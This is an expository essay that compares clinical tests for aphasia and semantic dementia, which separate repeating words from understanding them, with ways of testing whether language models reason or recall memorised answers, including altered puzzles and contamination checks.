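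Mixed transcortical aphasia is rare. *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression of mixed transcortical aphasia* (López-Barroso, Paredes-Pacheco et al., 2023) lists earlier surveys that found 4 cases among 1,200 people with acute stroke in Lausanne, 4 among 208 Bengali speakers with aphasia, and none in three other samples of more than 200 people each. *Language as a Threat* describes one person with the condition, a retired mathematics professor who understood almost nothing said to her but could repeat speech and sing familiar songs word for word.

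People with mixed transcortical aphasia often echo what they hear without being asked. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* (Mendez, 2002) describes a 58-year-old man who had a stroke and suddenly stopped answering people. He couldn't follow simple commands or name objects, yet he often repeated the examiner's words. A month after surgery on a blocked neck artery, he could repeat whole sentences fluently but still said very little of his own. An examiner who tested only repetition would have missed most of his impairment.

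### The 1968 case

The best-known case is a woman whom Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described in *Isolation of the Speech Area* (1968). Geschwind had given an early account of her in *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (1965). Carbon monoxide from a gas supply had damaged her brain, and in the almost ten years she lived afterwards, she never showed any sign of understanding language. She said nothing of her own accord except expletives, and she could do nothing for herself. But she echoed songs and what people said to her.

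Whitaker, in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*, adds that she pronounced words normally and kept a few stock expressions such as greetings. If someone gave her the first line of a song or proverb, she would finish it. When someone said "Ask me no questions", she replied "I'll tell you no lies", which is the usual ending of the saying but could pass for a witty answer. She also learned songs from the radio that were written after she fell ill, so she was not just replaying old memories.

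After her death, the researchers found that Broca's area, Wernicke's area and the arcuate fasciculus, the bundle of fibres connecting them, were intact, but much of the cortex around them was destroyed. Geschwind explained her behaviour with an idea from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein. Speech sounds could still reach Wernicke's area, pass along the fibres to Broca's area and come out as speech. But the words could not call up associations in the rest of the brain, so she didn't understand them. The rest of the brain also couldn't send anything to the speech area for her to express. Geschwind thought she could learn songs because the hippocampal region, which is important for forming memories, had also survived along with its connections.

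People with conduction aphasia show the reverse pattern, understanding speech but struggling to repeat it. One of them, when asked to repeat "president", said "I know who that is—Kennedy", but couldn't repeat the word. Geschwind therefore rejected the simpler explanation that repeating survives more damage because it is easier than understanding. The two conditions together form a double dissociation.

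It is harder to establish that she understood nothing at all. In a later comment on the case, Geschwind (1974) concluded more cautiously that comprehension is not a single ability, since she could complete common phrases and make some other discriminations but failed at others. The kind of response an examiner asks for also matters. In 1965 Geschwind described a man who couldn't make a fist when told to but could follow the command "Stand up, turn around twice and then sit down again". He had apraxia, difficulty carrying out movements on request, and an examiner who gave him only hand commands might have concluded that he didn't understand them. The woman could do nothing for herself, so she had few ways of showing what she understood.

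### The role of the right hemisphere

The isolation account assumes that the speech area in the left hemisphere is intact and does the repeating. In *Transcortical aphasia* (1991), Berthier, Starkstein and colleagues examined 21 consecutive patients and found damage inside the classical speech region about as often as outside it. When they injected the sedative amytal into the right hemisphere of two patients with damage inside the region, the patients could no longer repeat. Another patient could still repeat after damage to the left hemisphere but lost some of that ability after a second lesion, in the right. The right hemisphere seems to have contributed to repetition in these three patients.

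*Preserved repetition in thalamic afasia. A pathophysiological hypothesis* describes another patient who is hard to explain with the isolation account. The patient could repeat speech although scans showed severely reduced metabolism in almost all of the left hemisphere, except for a few regions, including areas for hearing.

López-Barroso and colleagues scanned three people while they silently repeated words. They scored the balance of brain activity from −1 (entirely on the right) to 1 (entirely on the left), and counted anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as balanced. Activity leaned right in one person (−0.37), was balanced in another (0.14) and leaned left in the third (0.27). The two sedation results are stronger evidence than these scans, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Also, two of the three people had largely recovered by the time of the scan,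 and only the person whose activity leaned right still had mixed transcortical aphasia.

The isolation account still explains the 1968 case well, because the post-mortem showed an intact speech area surrounded by damage, but it doesn't explain every case. Some patients can repeat speech without understanding it, whichever hemisphere does the repeating.

### Correcting grammar but not nonsense

Some people who echo speech do more than reproduce sounds. In 1976 Haiganoosh Whitaker described a woman with dementia who had almost no speech of her own but repeated what she heard. She corrected small grammatical errors in the examiner's sentences as she repeated them, but she repeated grammatical sentences that made no sense without correcting them. In *Repetition in the Transcortical Aphasias* (1978), Davis, Foldi and colleagues reported the same contrast.

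If an examiner says "The boys is hungry" and the person repeats it as "The boys are hungry," the person has done more than copy the sounds. They must in some way have registered that the subject was plural and that the verb didn't match. If the same person then repeats "The table is hungry" unchanged, they haven't applied the knowledge that tables don't eat. A person can therefore process the grammar of speech with little or no comprehension of what it is about. This is evidence from people for something like the distinction between formal and functional competence.

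The two kinds of sentence aren't equally easy to repair, which weakens the comparison. "The boys is hungry" needs one small change, but "The table is hungry" could become "The boy is hungry" or "The table is dirty", and nothing in the sentence favours either. Someone might notice that a sentence is odd and still repeat it, so it would help if examiners looked for other signs of noticing, such as hesitation.

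Stengel (1947), in *A clinical and psychological study of echo-reactions*, described a 60-year-old woman who had almost completely lost her understanding of speech. She usually finished simple sentences that he began, but was less likely to do so if he had deliberately included a grammatical mistake. She finished "Life is" with "hard" or "good", depending on her mood. When he said "Mr. Life is", she looked perplexed at first, then continued "A man." She completed "What did you have for" with breakfast, lunch or supper, depending on the time of day. Stengel thought that she had some knowledge of what the other person meant, and that this was a precursor of full comprehension. Her answers seem to show some sensitivity to meaning, although familiar phrases and the daily routine could account for several of them.

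Not everyone who can still repeat speech corrects its grammar. In *Transcortical sensory aphasia*, Coslett, Roeltgen and colleagues (1987) tested four people and proposed two subtypes. In one, the person can still repeat by recognising stored words. In the other, that route is damaged, and the person turns sounds directly into speech, as anyone does when repeating an invented word. This direct route gives no basis for correcting errors. *Mixed Transcortical Aphasia in Nonfamilial Dysphasic Dementia* (1988) describes a patient who seems to have relied on it and who didn't correct errors of grammar or meaning. A correction is therefore evidence about the person who makes it, not about echolalia in general.

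### When an echo carries meaning

Echoing speech does not always mean that a person has failed to understand it. *Thinking on Treating Echolalia in Aphasia* (Berthier, Torres-Prioris and López-Barroso, 2017) describes several types of echolalia, which differ in how much control the person has over the repetition.

| Type of echolalia | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Ambient echolalia and echoing approval | Echoes remarks addressed to other people |
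| Automatic | Echoes remarks addressed to them, usually word for word |
| Effortful | Echoes short fragments in slow, laboured speech |
| Mitigated | Echoes with some change of wording or intonation |

One person can show more than one type, and automatic echoes may become mitigated as the person recovers. Even automatic echoing can depend on the social situation. Stengel's 60-year-old patient echoed him when he spoke to her but not when he turned his back and spoke to someone else. When he covered her eyes so that she couldn't see whom he was addressing, she echoed him again.

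Mitigated echoes often come with a sensible reply. Stengel asked a woman with an intellectual disability whether she had any children, and she answered "Children? I am not married." The first word is an echo, but the rest shows that she understood. A 17-year-old in the same study could name a handkerchief and a pencil without echoing. When Stengel showed him a pound note, he couldn't name it and repeated the question instead. His echoes often meant that a question was too hard, and someone who heard only the echoes would have underestimated what he knew.

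Berthier and colleagues list several purposes that a mitigated echo can serve, including gaining time to plan an answer, emphasising an idea and contradicting the other speaker. They warn against assuming that mitigated echoes always help comprehension, because poor short-term memory for words or weak control over automatic responses can also produce them. They cite an old report of a bilingual patient who heard "What time is it?" and responded "Quelle heure est-il?" Translating the question normally takes some grasp of its meaning, but the patient still didn't answer it.

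People may also echo a command that they understand but can't carry out. Geschwind describes people with apraxia of the face who say "Cough" when asked to cough, and may say "Blow" when asked to blow out a match. Some of them follow commands with their limbs perfectly well, which shows that they understand speech.

Echolalia is common in autism and often communicative. McFayden, Kennison and Bowers (2022), in *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective*, cite estimates that 75 to 100 percent of autistic children repeat speech, but these come mostly from children with limited expressive language. Some echoes are immediate, and others come days or weeks later. A child might ask for juice by saying "Do you want some juice?", keeping the adult's pronoun, because adults say this before giving juice. McFayden and colleagues recommend building on such echoes to make them more effective. They also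 point out that researchers have no agreed definition of echolalia, so prevalence estimates may not all cover the same behaviour.

### Separating copying from understanding

These cases suggest that a test should score reproducing language separately from using it. An examiner might ask someone to repeat "Touch the comb with the pen", and later ask them to do it. Someone with mixed transcortical aphasia may be able to repeat the sentence but not follow it, while someone with conduction aphasia may show the opposite pattern. Apraxia can also prevent the action, so the examiner should let the person respond in another way, such as by choosing between pictures, before deciding that they haven't understood.

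A tester can also change the input so that copying and understanding lead to different answers. Let *a* be the answer to a familiar question and *a*′ the correct answer after a small change. Suppose that a system that understands the question (U) gives the correct answer 95 percent of the time in either version. A system that only recalls the familiar answer (R) gives *a* 95 percent of the time in either version, and happens to give *a*′ 2 percent of the time. The evidence from a correct answer is then

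original question: P(a | U) / P(a | R) = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1

altered question: P(a′ | U) / P(a′ | R) = 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5.

A correct answer to the original question doesn't distinguish the two systems, however hard the question looks, but a correct answer to the altered version is strong evidence of understanding. If a system answers the altered version with *a*, it has probably drawn on the original. Any other wrong answer may only mean that the question was difficult.

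This matters especially for language models because their training text can include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called training-data contamination. A model may then answer correctly from memory. Developers can search the training text for exact matches, but such a search easily misses paraphrases and translations. Altering the question doesn't require access to the training text.

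### Familiar problems with one thing changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied this idea to language models by changing a usual assumption in each of 11 kinds of task. For example, they asked for sums in base 9 as well as base 10. In base 10, 25 + 46 is 71. In base 9, 5 + 6 is eleven, which is one nine and two units, so you write 2 and carry 1, and the sum is 72. A model that ignores the change will answer 71.

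The researchers also included simpler questions to check whether the models had grasped the new assumption. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. This suggests that they had some general skill but also relied on familiarity with the original tasks. Their worse performance doesn't show that they were only reciting, since most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10 because they have practiced it far less.

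*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used smaller changes. The researchers turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The models' scores varied from one set of 100 to the next, and they tended to fall when the numbers changed. Some of that variation is to be expected. If a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

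√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 points, so scores of 86 and 94 on different sets would be unremarkable. A consistent fall in the average is better evidence, provided that the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder.

The same researchers also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the models' accuracy by up to 65 percent. The error may occur because school problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so using every number usually works.

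Two benchmarks from 2025 changed what the solver has to do. For *MATH-Perturb*, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 hard competition problems in two ways, one that left the original method usable and one that made it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points on the second kind. Those problems may be harder, but the researchers also found models applying the old method where it no longer worked, which difficulty alone doesn't explain. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used much easier problems, mostly elementary school ones with a phrase changed. Leading models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much as 60 percent of their performance.

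Those models are now old, so their scores shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. In a related result, Beger and colleagues found that 2026 models scored lower on new grid puzzles than on public ones. But the new puzzles were not altered copies of the public ones, so they may have been harder. To separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, researchers would need pairs of puzzles that people find equally hard.

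### An altered puzzle

Shane Frederick made the following puzzle famous in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? If the ball costs *x*, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10,

so *x* is 0.05, or 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, because they subtract $1.00 from the total.

Removing four words shortens the second statement to "the bat costs $1.00". The ball then costs $1.10 − $1.00, or 10 cents. An answer of 5 cents is correct only for the original puzzle. A model that answers 10 cents may have read the altered puzzle properly, or it may have made the mistake people commonly make on the original. The tester should therefore give both versions in separate conversations and award credit only if the model answers 5 cents on the original and 10 cents on the altered one.

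Changing the total to $1.30 helps distinguish two kinds of error. The correct answer to the altered puzzle becomes 30 cents. A model that repeats the famous answer will output 5 cents, while one that applies the famous method to the new numbers will output (1.30 − 1.00) / 2, or 15 cents. The second model can do the algebra but has applied it to a relationship that isn't in the question.

An answer of 15 cents still has several possible causes. The model may have recalled the method as soon as it recognised the puzzle, or it may have failed to notice the missing words, as people often do. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answered two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Their mistake doesn't show that they failed to understand the story. Asking a model to restate the question before answering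 can help separate these causes. If it puts "more than the ball" back in, it has lost track of the wording. If it restates the question correctly and still answers 15 cents, careless reading is a less likely explanation.

The model may also have detected the change and treated it as a typing error, which can be reasonable. Suppose that for every 20 people who leave out the four words by accident, 5 leave them out on purpose. When the words are missing, the chance that the person meant the original puzzle is 20 / 25, or 80 percent. A model that answers the original puzzle will then help four out of five of these people, but its answer will always count as wrong on the test.

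Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems were correct as written. Scores improved but stayed well below those on the original problems, so a suspected typo can explain only part of the loss. The instruction may also make a model read more carefully, which could account for some of the improvement. Another approach is to put the facts in a setting where missing words are implausible, such as a shop receipt that lists the bat at $1.00 and the total at $1.30. A fair scoring rule would also give full credit to a model that answers 30 cents and adds that the answer would be 15 cents if the bat cost $1.00 more than the ball. Unlike the number alone, that reply shows that the model noticed the difference between the puzzles.

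## Semantic dementia: losing knowledge while grammar survives

People with mixed transcortical aphasia can repeat words they don't understand but say very little of their own. People with semantic dementia can also repeat such words, but they talk fluently. They may repeat "violin" or "caterpillar" with no idea what it means, according to *An update on semantic dementia*. The disease erodes semantic memory but leaves most other abilities intact for a long time.

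### How the disease progresses

Neurologists had seen the condition by the 1890s. Montembeault, Brambati and colleagues (2018) recount in *Clinical, Anatomical, and Pathological Features in the Three Variants* that Paul Sérieux described a woman who gradually stopped understanding words while her memory and intelligence held up. After she died in 1897, Jules Déjerine found that both her temporal lobes had shrunk. Modern research began in 1975, when Elizabeth Warrington described three people who had trouble recognising objects and understanding words, although their senses were normal and they remembered events fairly well. Julie Snowden and colleagues named the disease semantic dementia in 1989.

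Speech grows vague as the disease advances. *An update on semantic dementia* describes it as fluent but empty of content, and *Frontotemporal Dementias* notes that people fall back on common words such as "thing". *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical exchange in which a clinician asks about a patient's comprehension and the patient replies, "What's comprehension?" The reply is grammatical and uses the word correctly as a noun.

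*Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* (Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues, 2007) measured this contrast. The 19 patients repeated 99.7 percent of single words correctly, but they averaged only 72.4 percent on a test of understanding words and 10.4 out of 60 on picture naming. They did better at understanding sentences (89.2 percent) because that test depended mostly on grammar. The woman with the lowest sentence score kept stopping to ask what words such as "pushes" and "pulls" meant.

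Even a good comprehension test can miss semantic dementia. The Token Test, for example, requires almost no knowledge beyond colours, shapes and sizes. In *Preservation of Person-Specific Semantic Knowledge in Semantic Dementia* (2015), Péron, Piolino and colleagues gave a 36-point version to five people with the disease. Two of them scored 33 and 34, although each could name only 30 of 80 pictures.

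People with semantic dementia lose fine distinctions before broad ones. Over 18 months, one patient called a picture of a duck "duck", then "swan", then "bird", then "animal". Warrington proposed that knowledge is organised as a hierarchy, with broad categories above specific ones, and that the disease damages the specific categories first. Another explanation is that knowledge is harder to lose when it applies to many things. Ducks share eyes and legs with many other animals but webbed feet with very few, so encounters with other animals reinforce what a person knows about legs more than what they know about webbed feet. Computer simulations that store only features like these, with no hierarchy, also lose specific knowledge first when researchers damage them.

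People with semantic dementia lose knowledge of rare and atypical things first. A patient may still name a cat, a dog and a horse but not a tiger or a zebra. Atypical things also tend to be rare, so it is hard to tell which property is responsible. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) separated the two with 16 sets of three items that people rated as equally familiar but not equally typical. People with semantic dementia named the typical items better, while healthy people did slightly better on the atypical ones.

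The same thing happened when patients only had to sort pictures into categories such as land, water and air animals. Rogers and colleagues left out items that healthy people disagreed about, such as penguins. People with semantic dementia sorted 91 percent of the more typical items correctly but only 64 percent of the least typical ones. Healthy people scored 98 percent on those least typical items. Familiarity had a separate effect on naming, and personal experience may matter too. Péron and colleagues found that their patients knew more about people they had met than about celebrities, even when caregivers rated the two groups of names as equally frequent and emotionally important.

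### A duck with four legs

Drawings show which parts of a concept a person has kept. In *A duck with four legs*, Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003) asked six people with semantic dementia to draw 64 things from their names. To keep artistic skill out of the scores, they had eight healthy people draw the same things and counted only the features that at least six of them included. On average, the patients drew 53 percent of these features and the healthy people drew 95 percent.

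The errors were consistently toward the typical. Tools and household objects lost their distinctive parts and came to look like boxes. Animals lost distinctive parts too, but they also gained parts they shouldn't have, and one patient drew a duck with four legs. Losing features wouldn't explain the extra legs, but four is the usual number for an animal. The patient still knew what animals are generally like but no longer knew how ducks differ from the rest.

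In a second experiment, three other patients copied pictures with the original in view, drew them from memory after about ten seconds, and drew the same things from their names. They made the fewest errors when copying and the most when drawing from names. The delayed drawings are especially informative because the task involves no words and the patient has just seen the animal, yet damaged knowledge still affected the drawing after only ten seconds. General forgetfulness is a less likely cause, since two of the three also tried to recall a complicated abstract figure, and one did so normally while the other was near the bottom of the normal range.

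Anand and colleagues collected drawings from 19 patients, some of them over several years. One patient's duck had a beak and two legs at first but four legs a year later. Another drew an aeroplane with four wings that looked just like the legs on his tiger. The patients didn't all draw the same things, so the collection doesn't show how common the error is.

Similar errors turn up in tasks that don't seem to test knowledge. People with semantic dementia often read "pint" to rhyme with "hint", as most words ending in "-int" do. Patterson, Lambon Ralph and colleagues predicted in 2006 that patients would do worst on rare, atypical items in six such tasks, including reading aloud and putting verbs into the past tense. Jefferies, Rogers and colleagues, in *"Pre-semantic" cognition revisited*, report errors toward the typical form in seven tasks. Researchers can look for this kind of error in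 language models too, since it shows up in the answers.

### Testing the same concepts in several ways

Someone who can't name a picture of a duck may not see it clearly, may not know what it is, or may know what it is but be unable to find the word. The Cambridge Semantic Battery helps separate these possibilities by testing the same 64 concepts (animals, birds, fruit, household items, tools and vehicles) in several tasks.

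In the naming task, the person names a drawing of each item. In word-picture matching, the examiner says a word and the person picks the matching picture out of ten. The other nine pictures show items from the same category, so knowing only that a duck is a bird isn't enough. The third task, the Camel and Cactus Test, tests knowledge of associations. For example, the person decides whether a camel goes with a cactus, a tree, a sunflower or a rose. The test has a picture version and a word version.

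The Camel and Cactus Test resembles an older one, the Pyramids and Palm Trees Test, which David Howard and Karalyn Patterson published in 1992. The older test has 52 sets of three items, again in words or pictures. In one set, the person chooses whether a palm tree or a pine tree goes with a pyramid. Someone who guesses every time will get about 26 right.

Bozeat and colleagues gave several of these tests to the six people who made the first set of drawings. The scores of four of these people show how the test formats compare.

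| Person | Naming (of 64) | Word-picture matching (of 64) | Pyramids, words (of 52) | Pyramids, pictures (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM | 61 | 63 | 43 | 46 |
| GC | 27 | 42 | 35 | 35 |
| JH | 10 | 27 | 31 | 40 |
| FM | 0 | 16 | Not tested | 34 |
| Healthy average | 62.3 | 63.7 | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| Expected from guessing | 0 | 6.4 | 26 | 26 |

GC scored as low on the picture version of Pyramids and Palm Trees as on the word version. The picture version doesn't require any words, so a loss of words alone wouldn't explain the score. Poor eyesight or poor reasoning wouldn't explain it either, because GC copied a complex figure normally and did reasonably well on a test of visual problem-solving. People with semantic dementia also have trouble identifying things by smell or touch. The simplest explanation is that recognizing things from words, pictures, smell or touch draws on the same knowledge,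 which is damaged.

DM's scores show the risk of testing in only one format. His naming was close to normal, but he scored below the healthy range on both versions of the association test. Bozeat and colleagues suggest that his daily vocabulary practice may explain his good naming. He had apparently kept the names but lost some of the knowledge that normally goes with them.

Pyramids and Palm Trees has its own weaknesses. Mehri, Mousavi and colleagues (2018), in *Normative data for the Pyramids and Palm Trees Test*, report that English norms treat a score below 47 as impaired. They had to change several pictures for Iran, such as replacing a church with a mosque. Their 270 healthy volunteers averaged 49.3 on the picture version with a standard deviation of 2.7, so some of them must have scored below 47. They also cite a study that found poor agreement when people took the test twice. A low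 score on this test alone is therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge.

### Knowing more than one can retrieve

Strokes can also make people fail at tasks with both words and pictures, but for a different reason. People know far more about a thing than any one task requires. *Emotion and location cues bias conceptual retrieval* (Lanzoni, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a newspaper, which people normally associate with reading. To swat a fly with one, you have to set that association aside and think of the newspaper as something you can roll up. Semantic control is the ability to bring the relevant knowledge to mind and suppress the rest. When a stroke damages this ability, researchers call the condition semantic aphasia.

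The ten people with semantic aphasia in this study averaged 93 percent on word-picture matching but 80 percent on the Camel and Cactus Test, which covers the same concepts. Healthy people also find the second test harder, so that drop proves little. The effect of cues is more informative. In one task, the patients had to match an ambiguous word to its less common meaning, such as "bank" to "river". They got 16.6 of 30 right without help, and 22.9 after hearing a sentence that pointed to the right meaning. This improvement suggests that they still had some of the knowledge they had failed to use, since such a sentence would be of little help to someone who had forgotten that rivers have banks.

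When the answer was the common meaning of the word, a misleading sentence about the other meaning cut the average from 24.9 to 19.3. Lanzoni and colleagues note that people with semantic aphasia name pictures almost perfectly when cued with the first sound of the word, but the sound "L" makes it harder for them to name a tiger, presumably because it suggests "lion".

Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia*, gave the same tests to ten people with each condition. The two groups had similar overall scores but made different errors. People with semantic dementia tended to name a related thing or a broader category. The stroke patients sometimes gave an association instead, such as "nuts" for a squirrel, which requires some knowledge of squirrels. When Rogers and colleagues asked people to list birds, one stroke patient said "parrot"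 and then "monkey, koala, cat, dog". On such lists, people with semantic dementia gave few answers, but only 5 percent were wrong, compared with about 35 to 44 percent for the stroke patients.

People who have trouble with planning and attention show a similar pattern. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* reports that they did poorly on the semantic tests, although they had not been selected for problems with meaning, and that their performance on the same item varied from task to task. This supports the idea that control, and not only knowledge, can limit a score.

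### Signs of lost and inaccessible knowledge

Warrington and her colleagues proposed several signs for telling whether knowledge is lost or merely inaccessible. In a 1996 study, she and Lisa Cipolotti compared four people who had semantic dementia with one who had had a stroke and one who had a tumour.

| Test | If knowledge is lost | If knowledge is inaccessible |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same items | The same ones fail | Different ones may fail |
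| Compare common and rare items | Rare items are much worse | Little difference |
| Give the first sound of a name | Little help | Often a great help |
| Wait longer between questions | Little help | Often helps |

Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 1993 that these signs did not follow from an explicit theory of how people store and retrieve knowledge. Without such a theory, it isn't clear why lost knowledge should produce consistent failures. Suppose someone has kept just enough knowledge of zebras to recognise a zebra half the time. They will pass a test on some days and fail it on others, which would wrongly suggest that the missing knowledge is inaccessible rather than lost. Another person may know all about zebras but have a retrieval problem that affects zebras every time, and their consistent failures would wrongly suggest that the knowledge is lost.

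Later results support the objection. Rogers and colleagues studied stroke patients who, in earlier research, had named common and rare things about equally well. When these patients had to give more specific names, such as "brie" instead of "cheese", they did worse on the rarer ones, and the gap was about as large as in people with semantic dementia. The second sign in the table therefore depends on how specific a name the examiner asks for.

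The same person can also appear to have both problems. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three people who consistently failed some items and named far fewer of the others when pictures appeared only briefly. The paper attributes this drop to an additional problem with access. But people with partly damaged knowledge might also need more time to recognise a picture, so the result doesn't establish that access was impaired too. A recent review, *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, counts four main theories of access problems and concludes that none explains all the findings.

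Rogers and colleagues think the distinction between storage and retrieval relies too heavily on an analogy with digital computers, which keep the two separate. In a neural network, the same connections hold knowledge and produce the answer, so it is less clear what a pure retrieval problem would be. They prefer to ask how much control a task requires.

Cues are still useful if the examiner interprets them cautiously. A correct answer after a cue is good evidence that the person had the knowledge, unless the cue gave the answer away. Failure after a cue is weaker evidence of loss, since another cue might have worked. *The semantic storage loss score* describes a test that gives the person several chances to succeed. When someone can't name an item, the examiner gives its first two sounds, and if that fails, asks the person to point to the item among similar pictures. The person is most likely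 to have lost knowledge of the items they fail at every step.

### Measuring item consistency

Item consistency, the degree to which the same items fail again, needs a calculation because some overlap will occur by chance. Suppose that a person fails 32 of the 64 items in each of two formats. If the failures are unrelated, each item has a one-in-two chance of failing in either format, and the expected number of shared failures is

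64 × (32/64) × (32/64) = 16.

Now compare one person who has 28 shared failures with another who has 17.

| Result | Person with 28 shared failures | Person with 17 shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in both formats | 28 | 17 |
| Failed only in the first | 4 | 15 |
| Failed only in the second | 4 | 15 |
| Passed in both | 28 | 17 |
| Same result in both formats | 56 of 64 (0.875) | 34 of 64 (0.531) |

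Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It equals

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Each person failed half the items in each format, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.75 for the first person and (0.531 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.06, for the second. Both people have the same total scores, but the first tends to fail the same items across formats, while the second person's failures overlap barely more than expected by chance. With these totals, the number of shared failures expected by chance has a standard deviation of about 2, so 17 is unremarkable and 28 is very unlikely.

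A high kappa doesn't show by itself that knowledge is lost, because some items are harder than others for nearly everyone. Suppose that 32 of the items are common and 32 are rare, and that the first person fails 3 common and 29 rare items in each format. If the failures within each group are unrelated, the expected overlap is

(3 × 3)/32 + (29 × 29)/32 ≈ 0.3 + 26.3 = 26.6.

The 28 shared failures now exceed the expected number by about 1.4 instead of 12. Most of the consistency arises because rare items are hard in both formats. Two different people would also tend to fail the same rare items, even though neither person's knowledge can affect the other's answers.

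This correction can overcorrect in semantic dementia, where patients may fail rare items because the disease has destroyed their knowledge of them. A better approach is to estimate difficulty from other people's results on the same items, including patients with similar total scores but a different disorder. If the failures of the patient being studied overlap much more than those of the comparison patients, difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the overlap.

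The choice of formats matters just as much, because comparing only words with pictures would have missed the difference between the stroke patients and people with semantic dementia. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph found that both groups were consistent between words and pictures when the task stayed the same. When the task required a different use of the knowledge, the stroke patients became inconsistent, while people with semantic dementia stayed consistent. A better comparison is between tasks such as naming a camel and choosing what goes with it.

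Consistency is also hard to measure when someone fails nearly everything. GC failed 37 of the 64 items at naming and 22 at word-picture matching. We would expect about 13 shared failures by chance (37 × 22 / 64), and the number could be anything from 0 to 22. FM failed all 64 items at naming, so every item FM failed at matching was automatically a shared failure, and the overlap can't be used to measure consistency.

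### Damage followed by relearning

The death of brain cells does not obviously explain why semantic dementia removes fine distinctions first. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, suggest that this pattern arises because patients keep relearning what they have lost. They trained a small neural network to list the features of objects from a hierarchy of categories, then deleted neurons from its middle layer a few at a time. In one condition they left the network alone after each deletion, and in the other they retrained it on the same objects.

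They compare the network's error at the broadest and finest levels of the hierarchy, expressed as a percentage of an untrained network's error.

| Training after each deletion | Error on broadest distinctions | Error on finest distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.25 | 79.88 |
| 200 rounds | 0.0 | 62.50 |

The network lost knowledge at every level without relearning, but with relearning it kept the broad distinctions and lost many of the fine ones, like the patient who still knew that a duck was an animal. When the researchers showed it some objects twice as often during relearning, it began to give the rarer objects the features of the common ones, an error similar to the four legs on the duck.

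The mathematics of the network helps to explain this. It is linear, which means that it turns an input x into an output by multiplying it by two tables of numbers, W₁ and W₂:

output = W₂W₁x.

With k neurons left in the middle layer, the product W₂W₁ has rank at most k, so the network can represent at most k independent distinctions. Before relearning, each neuron contributes to many distinctions, so deleting one partly damages them all. Retraining reduces the total error most when the few remaining neurons represent the distinctions that affect the most features, such as whether something is an animal, rather than those that affect only a few, such as whether it is a duck or a swan.

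It is too early to conclude that relearning causes the pattern in people. Earlier networks produced similar errors without relearning, but they used a threshold to turn each output into a yes or no. Jarvis and colleagues found that relearning was necessary in networks without such a threshold, and nobody knows which kind is closer to the brain. The model also received perfect feedback on every object after each deletion, which patients don't get. A study could test the idea by tracking which things patients encounter most often and whether they remember the distinctive features of those things for longer.

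## Rare items, typical errors and changed formats in tests of models

People with semantic dementia do worst on rare things, err toward the typical, and tend to fail the same items in words and in pictures. Researchers have looked for similar patterns in language models, usually for reasons unrelated to dementia. Finding one of these patterns in a model doesn't show that it has the same cause as in dementia. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, have it but not use it, or misread the question or picture, and further tests are needed to tell which.

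### Rare answers to easy questions

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "well" becomes "jryy". Decoding takes the same steps whether the sentence is strange or ordinary, so the probability of the message shouldn't affect accuracy. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't.

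They had predicted this from the fact that training rewards models for predicting text. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

If a model carried out every step perfectly, the first factor would be zero for all wrong answers, and the second would make no difference. Suppose instead that the model shifts letters unreliably, so that the coded text favours the right message over a wrong one by only 4 to 1. If the wrong message is 20 times as common as the right one, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong message.

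Models also made errors on unusual tasks. In shift ciphers, a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The error is fluent English, and it replaces something unusual with something more common, as people with semantic dementia do when they read "pint" to rhyme with "hint".

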